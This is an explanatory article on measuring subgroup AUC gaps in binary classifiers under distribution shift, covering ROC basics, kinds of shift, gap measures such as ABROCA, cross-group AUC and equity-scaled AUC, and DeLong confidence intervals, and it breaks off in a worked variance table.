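# Subgroup AUC gaps in binary classifiers under distribution shift

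## ROC curves, AUC, subgroups and kinds of distribution shift

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as patients who will return to hospital within a month and patients who will not. Most binary classifiers first produce a score, which is higher when the outcome looks more likely, and a person or a cut-off rule then uses the score to make a decision. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. AUC is often higher for one demographic group than for another, and the difference is called the subgroup AUC gap. The gap can grow, shrink or change sign under distribution shift, which occurs when a model is applied to data unlike those its developers used.

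### From scores to a curve

Let X stand for the features of a case (age, blood tests, income), Y for its label, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and S = f(X) for the score that the model f assigns. "Positive" only means that the outcome occurred, so a loan default is a positive. To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold t and flags every case with S ≥ t. Two rates then describe the result:

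TPR(t) = P(S ≥ t ∣ Y = 1)

FPR(t) = P(S ≥ t ∣ Y = 0)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. Both rates rise as the threshold becomes less strict. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold t, from the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. Scores unrelated to the outcome give the diagonal between these corners. Perfect scores give a curve that runs up the left edge and then along the top.

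The area under this curve (AUC) also has an interpretation that requires no threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient is rated as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC can be estimated by comparing every positive with every negative. Each pair counts as 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative scores higher, and the estimate is the average over all pairs.

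For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

| | Negative 0.7 | Negative 0.4 | Negative 0.3 | Negative 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Positive 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Positive 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The pairs earn 9½ points out of a possible 12, so the AUC is 0.79.

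The area under the ROC curve is the same number. Each of the four negatives takes up a strip one quarter of the plot's width, and the height of the curve over that strip is the share of positives scoring above that negative. The height is one third over the strip for 0.7, and 1 over the strips for 0.3 and 0.1. At 0.4 a positive and a negative cross the threshold together, so the curve slopes from two thirds up to 1, with an average height of five sixths. The average of the four heights is the area, 0.79. Hanley and McNeil did the same calculation on real ratings from one reader, who graded 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans make 2,958 pairs, with a total of 2,642 points, for an AUC of 0.893.

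Because the AUC is computed by comparing scores within pairs, it depends only on their order. Halving or squaring every score in the example leaves it at 0.79. The AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, such as whether 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. It also doesn't depend on the balance between positives and negatives, because every pair contains exactly one of each. If the example had ten copies of each negative, there would be 120 pairs earning 95 points, which is the same fraction.

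### Two groups, four score distributions

Let A denote the group a person belongs to. With two groups, a and b, and two labels, the model's scores have four distributions, one each for positives in group a, negatives in group a, positives in group b and negatives in group b. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) divided their test data this way in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They studied models that score online comments for toxicity, and they separated toxic from non-toxic comments both among those that mention a particular identity and among the rest, which they called the background.

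The within-group AUC uses only two of the four distributions. If S⁺ is the score of a random positive from group a and S⁻ the score of a random negative from the same group, then

AUC(a) = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

and group b does not enter. Suppose the seven cases above are group a, and group b has positives at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and negatives at 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The same count gives 4 + 2½ + 1 = 7½ points out of 12, an AUC of 0.63 against 0.79 in group a.

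If we next add 0.2 to every score in group b, the order within b doesn't change and AUC(b) is still 0.63, but two of b's four negatives now outscore two of a's three positives. That would matter a great deal to a lender with a single cut-off, but it doesn't affect any within-group AUC. Borkan and colleagues call this pattern a score shift and measure it separately with cross-group AUCs, which compare the positives of one group with the negatives of the other. The pooled AUC mixes within-group and cross-group pairs. A within-group AUC does measure what they call low subgroup separability, where the scores of one group's positives and negatives are mixed together.

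A good overall AUC can hide a group whose AUC is close to 0.5. If a hospital offers follow-up visits to the patients with the highest readmission scores, the selection within such a group is nearly random, and people who badly need a visit miss out. In lending, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that the AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a US credit score, was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for those with higher incomes. The score is therefore worse at distinguishing borrowers who will repay from those who will default in those groups. US federal prisons use a tool named PATTERN to predict reoffending, and eligible prisoners in its lower risk levels can earn credit towards early release faster. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) put its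 AUC between 0.745 and 0.776 for people released in fiscal 2019, based on their last assessment before release. Those figures separate men from women but pool racial groups, so they do not show whether the ranking is equally good in each racial group. The review did find that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, but that is a calibration error, which can occur with or without an AUC gap.

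### Two meanings of "shift"

Researchers use "shift" for two different comparisons, often with the same technical terms. One compares groups within a single population at one time, where P(X, Y ∣ A = a) differs from P(X, Y ∣ A = b). The other compares the source data on which developers built a model with the target data on which someone later uses it, where P_src(X, Y, A) differs from P_tgt(X, Y, A). *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for differences in features between groups. A survey, *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), uses the same term for differences in features between source and target.

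AUC can differ between subgroups even when nothing changes from source to target, so it matters which kind of shift is meant. Pfohl and colleagues show this for an optimal model, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given the features. They assume that source and target match and that the data represent the population properly, then consider six ways in which groups can differ. None of the six guarantees that the model performs equally well in every group. Because the model is already optimal, collecting more data of the same kind would not close the gap.

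A change from source to target can still change the gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. A two-point drop overall may not worry a clinician, but the drop within a subgroup can be large enough to cause harm. Their example uses accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to AUC. The change may also affect only some groups. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes an "asymmetric" case in which one group's features change between source and target while the other's do not. According to the paper, this is likely when the training data covered one group fully but only part of the other's range. The score distributions of the group that shifted can then change while the other group's stay the same, which changes the gap.

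A difference between groups in the training data can also be recast as a shift from source to target. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, suggest that a domain expert decide which causal routes from group membership to the data are unfair, then consider a target dataset, possibly hypothetical, without them. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on that dataset. This approach requires a judgement about what is unfair, which cannot be derived from the data.

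### The kinds of shift in symbols

Let P and Q be the two distributions being compared. They can be groups a and b in one dataset, or the same group in the source and the target. The first four rows of the table apply to both kinds of comparison, while the last row applies only to source and target.

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) ≠ Q(X) | P(Y ∣ X) = Q(Y ∣ X) | |
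| Outcome shift | P(Y ∣ X) ≠ Q(Y ∣ X) | P(X) = Q(X), in the pure case | Concept shift |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) = Q(X ∣ Y) | Label shift, prior probability shift, target shift |
| Presentation shift | P(X ∣ Y) ≠ Q(X ∣ Y) | P(Y) = Q(Y), in the pure case | Presentation disparity |
| Change in group shares | P_src(A) ≠ P_tgt(A) | P_src(X, Y ∣ A) = P_tgt(X, Y ∣ A) | Demographic shift |

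Rising wages can cause covariate shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) points out that an old model that rates people by income may gradually fail as wages rise generally. This is covariate shift only if people with a given income remain as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen along with wages, the same salary buys less and P(Y ∣ X) has changed as well. Features also differ between groups at a single point in time. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), low-income, young and minority consumers in the United States more often have "thin" credit files, with little borrowing on record.

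The same credit-scoring paper gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of outcome shift. Applicants have similar features to last year's, but more of them default. Singh and colleagues separate the effects of covariate shift and outcome shift by changing one thing at a time. They first swap in the target's features while holding P(Y ∣ X) at its source value, then swap in the target's P(Y ∣ X). They do this within subgroups because the two shifts need different fixes and may affect different people.

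A disease becoming more or less common is the natural example of prevalence shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a hospital with a model trained on data from 2019. By 2023, an environmental cause has made the disease much more common in one demographic group but not the other. Within each group, sick people have the same symptoms as before and healthy people still look healthy, so P(X ∣ Y) stays the same in both groups while P(Y) changes in only one.

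In presentation shift, the appearance of the disease differs. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes chest X-rays in which doctors diagnose one group later than another, so the same condition appears more advanced in that group. Jones and Glocker give a similar example, where inconsistent referral rules send patients in different places for an ultrasound at different stages of illness. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns that with data like these, the disease may not be equally predictable in every group.

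These four kinds overlap because the same joint distribution P(X, Y) can be split in two ways, as P(X) P(Y ∣ X) or as P(Y) P(X ∣ Y). Covariate and outcome shift belong to the first split, prevalence and presentation shift to the second. A shift that changes only one factor in one split usually changes both factors in the other. For example, a symptom might occur in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. If 10% of a group is sick, 26% of the group has the symptom, and 31% of those with the symptom are sick. If the prevalence rises to 30%, those figures become 38% and 63%. P(X) and P(Y ∣ X) have both changed, although P(X ∣ Y) has stayed the same.

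Choosing a split is therefore partly a claim about causes. Pfohl and colleagues use the first split where the features help cause the outcome, as income does with default, and the second where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Data alone may not settle the choice, because under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no analysis of the data can tell covariate shift from prevalence shift. Some checks are possible with labels from both sides of the comparison. Pfohl and colleagues tested whether the outcome still depended on race and ethnicity, given the features, in two prediction tasks from US census survey data. They found less evidence of dependence when predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, so differences between groups in that task are closer to covariate shift. They found more evidence when predicting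 enrolment in public health insurance, and knowing a person's group improved those predictions for nearly every group.

A change in group shares alters how much of the population each group makes up, but not the distribution within any group. For example, a clinic might move to a district with many more pensioners, so that older patients go from a fifth of its list to half, while the patients in each age group are similar to those it saw before. The pooled feature distribution is a mixture of the group distributions, weighted by the groups' shares, so it changes even though the distribution within each group stays the same. An analyst who looks only at pooled data could mistake this for covariate shift. *ProME* (2026) uses the related term "subpopulation shift" for changing shares of fixed groups, but defines those groups by the label together with another attribute. If sick and healthy pensioners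 count as separate groups, a change in their relative shares also changes how common the disease is among pensioners, which is prevalence shift in the terms above.

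## How the gap between groups is defined

The simplest definition is a subtraction. For groups a and b, the signed AUC gap is

gap = AUC(a) − AUC(b)

In the fourteen-case example above, AUC(a) is 0.792 and AUC(b) is 0.625, so the gap is 0.167 and the model ranks people in group a more accurately. Many papers drop the sign. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, used the absolute gap, |AUC(a) − AUC(b)|, to study how a model is affected when doctors test one group of patients less often than another. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a way to audit clinical risk models, defines the gap in the same way. Dropping the sign does little harm if both AUCs are also reported, but otherwise it can hide a change in which group has the higher AUC when the data shift. For example, if group a leads by 0.03 in the source and group b leads by 0.03 in the target, the absolute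 gap is 0.03 both times.

For more than two groups, Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommend subtracting the lowest group AUC from the highest. They were advising teams that build maths-learning tools for low-income middle schools and wanted one number that every team could compute, whatever its model. The groups may overlap, so an analyst can include both girls and Hispanic girls. The gap depends only on the highest and lowest AUCs, so group AUCs of 0.85, 0.84 and 0.75 give the same gap as 0.85, 0.76 and 0.75. Adding a group can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a gap across twelve groups isn't comparable with a gap across two.

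The gap can also be defined as a ratio. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) calls AUC(a) / AUC(b) the "balanced group AUC", with 1 meaning equality. Ratios are awkward because a model that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, not 0. For example, AUCs of 0.55 and 0.60 have the same ratio as 0.88 and 0.96, about 0.92. But in the first case the weaker group's improvement over chance is only half the other group's (0.05 against 0.10), while in the second it is more than four fifths (0.38 against 0.46).

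### Equal areas under different curves

All of these measures start from the area under each group's ROC curve, and two curves with different shapes can have the same area. Suppose that in group a, half the positives score above every negative, while the other half are mixed evenly among the negatives. In group b, half the negatives score below every positive, and the other half are mixed evenly among the positives. In either group, half of the positive–negative pairs are certain to be in the right order and the rest are coin flips, so both AUCs are 0.75 and the gap is zero. The error rates are far apart all the same:

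| False positive rate | True positive rate, group a | True positive rate, group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

A screening programme that can tolerate false alarms for 10% of healthy people would find 55% of the sick people in group a but only 20% of those in group b. If it can tolerate false alarms for 50%, it would find 75% of the sick people in group a and all of those in group b.

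Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced a measure that picks this up, the Absolute Between-ROC Area or ABROCA. If ROC_a(t) is the true positive rate of group a at false positive rate t, then

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_a(t) − ROC_b(t)| dt

*Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) explains that ABROCA uses the absolute value because the curves can cross. Without it, the area where group a's curve is higher would offset the area where group b's is higher, leaving the signed AUC gap. In the example above, each of those areas is 0.083, so ABROCA is 0.167 while the AUC gap is 0. When one curve is never below the other, as in the fourteen-case example, ABROCA equals the absolute AUC gap.

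Gardner and colleagues designed ABROCA for education, where a school may use the same dropout prediction for several kinds of help and hasn't fixed a threshold in advance. They used it to compare male and female students across 44 online courses with more than four million learners, and found that it varied with the algorithm and the features. They also point out that adding randomness to one group's predictions can push ABROCA to zero. Doing this also closes an AUC gap, so any gap should be read alongside each group's AUC. Because ABROCA can't be negative, sampling noise alone raises it above zero, so *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tests it against data with shuffled group labels.

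### Comparing positives in one group with negatives in another

None of the measures so far compares a person in group a with a person in group b. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the cross-group AUC for this purpose:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a random positive from a scores higher than a random negative from b)

with ties again counting as half. Swapping the groups gives xAUC(b, a), which is a different quantity, and Kallus and Zhou call the difference between the two the xAUC disparity. The next table works these out for the fourteen cases, before and after adding 0.2 to every score in group b.

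| | Original scores | Group b raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC(a) | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| AUC(b) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| xAUC(a, b) | 0.792 | 0.583 |
| xAUC(b, a) | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| xAUC disparity | 0.125 | −0.250 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.719 | 0.708 |

The AUC gap stays at 0.167, while the xAUC disparity changes sign and doubles in magnitude. Pooled AUC changes little because one cross-group AUC rises while the other falls.

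Kallus and Zhou's main example uses data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had accused the tool of bias because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The vendor replied, among other things, that the AUC was similar in both groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the same data, treating defendants who did not reoffend within two years as positives and those who committed a violent offence as negatives. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But given a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who committed a violent offence, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60.4% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%. A second model, trained to optimise ranking directly, gave nearly the same results.

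Reoffenders of each race can also be compared with all non-reoffenders, and non-reoffenders of each race with all reoffenders. White reoffenders ranked above a random non-reoffender 64.1% of the time, and Black reoffenders 76.6%. The difference was smaller for non-reoffenders, who ranked below a random reoffender 78.1% of the time if white and 69.8% if Black, so the disparity came more from low scores for white reoffenders than from high scores for Black non-reoffenders. Cross-group AUCs can differ even when the within-group gap is zero to three decimal places. In data from the Framingham heart study, the AUC was 0.768 both for women and for everyone else, but the two cross-group AUCs were 0.737 and 0.795.

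An xAUC disparity can occur even when the scores are correct. Suppose everyone in group a has a true risk of 60%, everyone in group b has a true risk of 40%, and the model returns those risks as scores. Every positive in a outscores every negative in b, and no positive in b outscores any negative in a, so the xAUCs are 1 and 0. The model could not be more accurate with the information it has. In such a case, methods that reduce xAUC differences may have to move scores away from the true risks.

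Borkan and colleagues handle many groups by comparing comments that mention each identity with the other comments, called the background. Their BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is xAUC(background, g), and their BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is xAUC(g, background). A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments mentioning the group often score above toxic background comments, which leads to false positives. This is likely when a model has learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments mentioning the group often score below harmless background comments, so they will fall below a moderator's threshold.

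A score shift can also be too small to misorder any positive–negative pair, and then all of these AUCs stay at 1. To catch such shifts, Borkan and colleagues compare the scores of subgroup positives with those of background positives. Their positive average equality gap is ½ minus the probability that a random background positive outscores a random subgroup positive. It is zero when neither tends to score higher.

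### What pooled AUC is made of

Every positive–negative pair in a dataset with two groups is one of four kinds, so pooled AUC is a weighted sum of four terms:

AUC_pooled = w_aa AUC(a) + w_bb AUC(b) + w_ab xAUC(a, b) + w_ba xAUC(b, a)

Each weight is the share of pairs of that kind. If r_a and s_a are the shares of all positives and all negatives who belong to group a, and r_b and s_b are the same shares for group b, then w_aa = r_a s_a, w_ab = r_a s_b, w_ba = r_b s_a and w_bb = r_b s_b. These shares depend on a group's size and prevalence. If group a makes up a fraction q_a of the population and has prevalence π_a, and the overall prevalence is p, then r_a = q_a π_a / p and s_a = q_a (1 − π_a) / (1 − p).

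A small group's own AUC has little effect on pooled AUC, which is a weighted sum of within-group and cross-group AUCs. A group that makes up 10% of the population, with the same prevalence as everyone else, supplies 10% of positives and 10% of negatives, so its own AUC has a weight of 0.01. If that AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and nothing else changed, pooled AUC would fall by 0.003. The cross-group terms, which compare this group with everyone else, have a combined weight of 0.18.

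Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, use an extreme case that is easy to work through. Number the groups 1 and 2, and let the score be 4 × group + label. Negatives in group 1 score 4 and positives score 5, while negatives in group 2 score 8 and positives score 9. Within each group the ranking is perfect, so both AUCs are 1 and the gap is zero. Every positive in group 2 also outscores every negative in group 1, so xAUC(2, 1) is 1. But no positive in group 1 outscores any negative in group 2, so xAUC(1, 2) is 0. If the groups are equally large and half the people in each are positive, all four weights are ¼ and

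AUC_pooled = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75

A hospital that used this score to fill limited beds would admit every healthy person in group 2 before any sick person in group 1. A zero AUC gap therefore does not show that a model ranks people fairly across groups. With ten groups of equal size built the same way, pooled AUC would be 0.55, close to the 0.5 of a random ranking, although each group's AUC would still be 1.

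Pooled AUC can also be higher than the AUC in any group. In the example with true risks of 60% and 40%, everyone in a group has the same score, so both within-group AUCs are 0.5. With equally large groups, w_ab is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and pooled AUC is 0.60. This is not an average of the within-group AUCs, and neither is the pooled AUC of 0.75 in the case where both within-group AUCs are 1. Statisticians call a measure noncollapsible if its pooled value need not be an average of its within-group values.

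Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give a six-case example in which the pooled AUC is 0.889 but one group's own AUC is 0.5. They contrast AUC with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Each person contributes one squared error to the Brier score, so the overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. The overall AUC is not such an average because it is calculated from pairs of people, who may belong to different groups.

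This matters for equity-scaled AUC, a measure common in medical imaging that combines overall performance and group differences. *Fair Distillation* (2024) describes it as the overall AUC, scaled down when group AUCs differ from it:

ES-AUC = AUC_pooled / (1 + Σ_g |AUC_pooled − AUC(g)|)

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, measure fairness on skin, breast and chest images with equity-scaled AUC, which divides the pooled AUC by one plus the sum of the absolute differences between it and each group's AUC. For the fourteen original cases, this gives 0.719 / (1 + 0.073 + 0.094) = 0.616. Because the formula compares each group with the pooled AUC, not with the other groups, it can penalize a model even when the AUC gap is zero. The score 4 × group + label gets 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, and the exactly correct risks of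 60% and 40% get 0.60 / 1.2 = 0.5. Equity-scaled AUC therefore depends partly on how cases rank across groups, although it looks like a comparison of group AUCs, and it can't distinguish a harmful difference in scores from an accurate one.

### Winning in every group and losing overall

Because the weights depend on group shares, a change in those shares can alter pooled AUC, and even which of two models has the higher pooled AUC, while every within-group and cross-group AUC stays the same. For example, the score 4 × group + label has an AUC of 1 within each group, while a second model has an AUC of 0.80 both within each group and across groups. In an equal mixture of two groups, the first score has a pooled AUC of 0.75, below the second model's 0.80. Its pooled AUC is higher only if one group makes up more than about 72% of the population. Comparing models on pairs of groups doesn't always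 show which has the higher AUC when there are more groups. Compared with a model whose AUC is 0.71 everywhere, the first score has a higher pooled AUC on every mixture of two groups, where it is at least 0.75, but a lower one on an equal mixture of three, where it drops to 0.67.

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in real scores from 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty about its answers. They used 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks. The groups were the tasks, not demographic groups, and AUC measured how well an uncertainty score separated wrong answers from right ones. For each of the 595 possible pairs of methods, they picked the better one on half of the data and checked the results on the other half. In 239 pairs, the chosen method had the higher AUC on all four tasks, but in 66 of those pairs (28%), it had the lower AUC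 on some mixture of the tasks.

The researchers then replaced each score with its rank within its task, which gave every method nearly the same score distribution on all four tasks. They learned the conversion on the first half of the data and applied it to the second half. All 66 reversals disappeared. This is consistent with a theorem in the paper that if each method's scores have the same distribution in every group, a method that wins in every group also wins on every mixture.

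The count of 66 depends on the details of this dataset. The first half of the data had 62 reversals of the same kind, and only 13 of them persisted in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer that the team tried. A separate test on distorted photographs compared four confidence scores in pairs, with four families of distortion as the groups. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, one score beat the other in every family, and in all 15 it also won on every mixture. Alignment also erases real differences in risk between groups. Applied to the true risks of 60% and 40%, it would give both groups the same scores and lower pooled AUC from 0.60 to 0.50.

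### One number for each group

With k groups there are k² within-group and cross-group AUCs, or 25 for five groups. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number per group, the group-level AUC (gAUC). It is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all positive–negative pairs that include at least one member of the group.

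One test of the gAUC used US health records and PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association that predict cardiovascular disease. The test set had 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed cardiovascular disease caused by plaque build-up in the arteries. Hispanic or Latino patients had a higher within-group AUC than other patients (0.781 against 0.777) but a lower gAUC (0.710 against 0.785). Of the three racial groups reported, Asian patients had the highest within-group AUC (0.785, against 0.773 for white and 0.772 for Black patients) but the lowest gAUC (0.710, against 0.789 and 0.790). For patients with public insurance, the gAUC was higher than the within-group AUC (0.825 against 0.676).

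These differences show that cross-group ranking varies, but it is hard to tell from them which group is worse off. Wang and colleagues also computed a version that accounts for when each person fell ill, and the order flipped. Hispanic or Latino patients scored 0.841 against 0.775 for others, and publicly insured patients scored only 0.630. One possible reason is that the metric merges two kinds of cross-group pair. If a model gives a group high scores, the group's sick members outrank healthy people in other groups, but its healthy members also wrongly outrank sick people in other groups. The average can be high or low depending on how many pairs of each kind there are. For the score 4 × group + label, both groups get a gAUC of 0.67, which shows that there is a problem but not that it affects group 1. Wang and colleagues caution that estimates for small groups are highly uncertain and that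 the metric should not replace more detailed error analyses.

### Calibration, thresholds and costs

AUC doesn't measure calibration, so an AUC gap can't show that a model predicts half the true risk for everyone in group b. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 10% would then miss those in group b whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. *KAISEN* therefore reports calibration error by group next to the AUC gap. It sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of people in that bin who were positive.

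AUC also averages over cut-offs that might never be used. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that a group's AUC minus ½ equals the average of TPR − FPR over cut-offs distributed like that group's own scores. Two groups with different score distributions are therefore averaged over different cut-offs. The paper suggests weighting the cut-offs identically in both groups, with the actual policy as the natural choice of weights. For a court that detains everyone with a score above 7, all the weight would go on that one cut-off. With a single cut-off of 0.5 in the fourteen-case example, TPR − FPR is 0.42 in group a and 0.17 in group b. If group b's scores rise by 0.2, its TPR − FPR falls to −0.08, which is worse than flagging people at random, while AUC(b) remains 0.625.

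The same model can look good or bad depending on which threshold-based metric is used. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested ways to make predictions of death in hospital fairer. Reweighting the training data brought false positive rates close to zero in every ethnic, gender and insurance group, but it also cut the median true positive rate across ethnic groups from 0.70–0.96 to roughly 0.15–0.45. The reweighted model would look successful on false positive rates alone, even though it missed most of the deaths in every ethnic group.

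How much such errors matter depends on the harm they cause. Net benefit, a standard measure in medicine, is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, where the treatment threshold sets the weight. Treating everyone above 10% risk implies that one true positive is worth nine false positives. With that weighting, if each group in the earlier example of two crossing ROC curves has 1,000 people, 200 of them sick, the net benefit at a false positive rate of 10% is 101 true positives in group a and 31 in group b. At 50% it is 106 and 156, so the disadvantaged group changes from b to a even though the AUC gap is zero in both cases. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) adds that ordinary net benefit is zero in every group if nobody receives treatment, even when one group is much sicker. Its adapted version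 includes the share of people who would be healthy without any model.

### Which definition fits which use

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, found 62 fairness metrics in the literature, so the choice of metric needs a reason. The choice among ranking measures depends mainly on who competes with whom. If a health service runs separate screening programmes for men and women, each with its own places, nobody compares a man's score with a woman's. The within-group AUCs then fully describe the ranking, and their signed difference shows which programme ranks better.

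When everyone is ranked on one list, such as patients competing for the same intensive care beds, errors in ranking members of one group against members of another determine who gets a place. Chang and colleagues report both the AUC gap and the xAUC gap because hospitals often treat a fixed number of patients from the top of a list. The two xAUCs are worth reporting separately, along with the prevalence in each group, since a difference between the xAUCs may reflect a real difference in risk. Where a single cut-off is already in use, the error rates at that cut-off are more informative than any AUC.

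The signed within-group gap has a practical advantage over measures based on pooled AUC for tracking a model under distribution shift, because it does not change when only the group shares change. At the clinic that gained more pensioners, the gap between any two age groups stays the same, but pooled AUC and equity-scaled AUC can both change, which could be mistaken for a change in the model's fairness.

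## Estimating the gap and its confidence interval

The gap of 0.167 in the fourteen-case example comes from only seven people in each group, and another fourteen people would probably have produced a different gap. A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps compatible with the data. Computing it requires the standard error of each group's AUC.

### From placement values to a standard error

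If a group has m positives and n negatives, the usual estimate of its AUC is the pair count from the first section, written as a formula:

AUC = (1 / mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(i, j)

where h(i, j) is the 1, ½ or 0 that positive i earns against negative j. Apart from the division by mn, this is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians have long used to compare two samples. Treating the twelve pairs in group a as twelve independent trials would give a standard error of 0.12. That is too small, because every positive appears in four pairs and every negative in three, so one unusual person affects several pairs at once.

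The standard solution, DeLong's method from 1988, works with people instead of pairs. It gives each positive a placement value, the share of negatives it outscores, and gives each negative the share of positives that outscore it. Ties again count as half.

| Group a | Placement values | Mean | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.792 | 0.036 |
| Negatives 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.333, 0.833, 1, 1 | 0.792 | 0.100 |

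Both means equal the AUC. The AUC is therefore an average over the positives and also an average over the negatives, and its variance has a part for each:

Var(AUC) ≈ (variance of positives' placements) / m + (variance of negatives' placements) / n

For group a, the variance is 0.036/3 + 0.100/4 = 0.037, so the standard error is 0.19. For group b, the same calculation gives a variance of 0.067 and a standard error of 0.26.

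If the groups have no people in common and the model is fixed, the errors in the two AUCs are independent and their variances add:

Var(gap) = Var(AUC(a)) + Var(AUC(b))

The sum is 0.104, and its square root, 0.32, is the standard error of the gap. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated gap, from −0.47 to 0.80, so the data provide almost no evidence about which group the model ranks better.

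Brunner and Konietschke (2024) show in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* that DeLong's variance can be biased in small samples, by an amount that depends on the score distributions. They derive an unbiased version from the same placement values. Grendár (2025) derives the same correction differently in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, and his formulas imply that DeLong's variance is too large on average. For group a, the unbiased version gives a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.19. The difference soon becomes negligible as the sample grows.

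Software usually offers two versions of DeLong's test. The correlated version compares two models scored on the same people, and subtracts a covariance. The independent version compares two groups of different people. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the independent version to compare each subgroup with everyone outside it. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an audit of skin cancer models, describes the reverse, using the correlated version to compare groups and the independent version to compare models on the same group. Mistakes like this can make a confidence interval too narrow or too wide.

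### The small group's positives set the precision

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper also gives a formula that needs only the AUC and the two counts, so it works before any data exist or when a publication reports nothing else:

Var(AUC) = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here A is the AUC, Q₁ = A / (2 − A) is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) is the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. These expressions assume exponential score distributions. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of lung failure, used the formula to check its sample size. With an expected AUC of 0.75, 41 positives and 152 negatives, the standard error is 0.047.

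Suppose an audit finds an AUC of 0.85 in group a, with 500 positives and 4,500 negatives, and 0.80 in group b, with 40 positives and 360 negatives.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| A(1 − A) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) | 8.30 | 1.04 |
| (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) | 263.56 | 25.53 |
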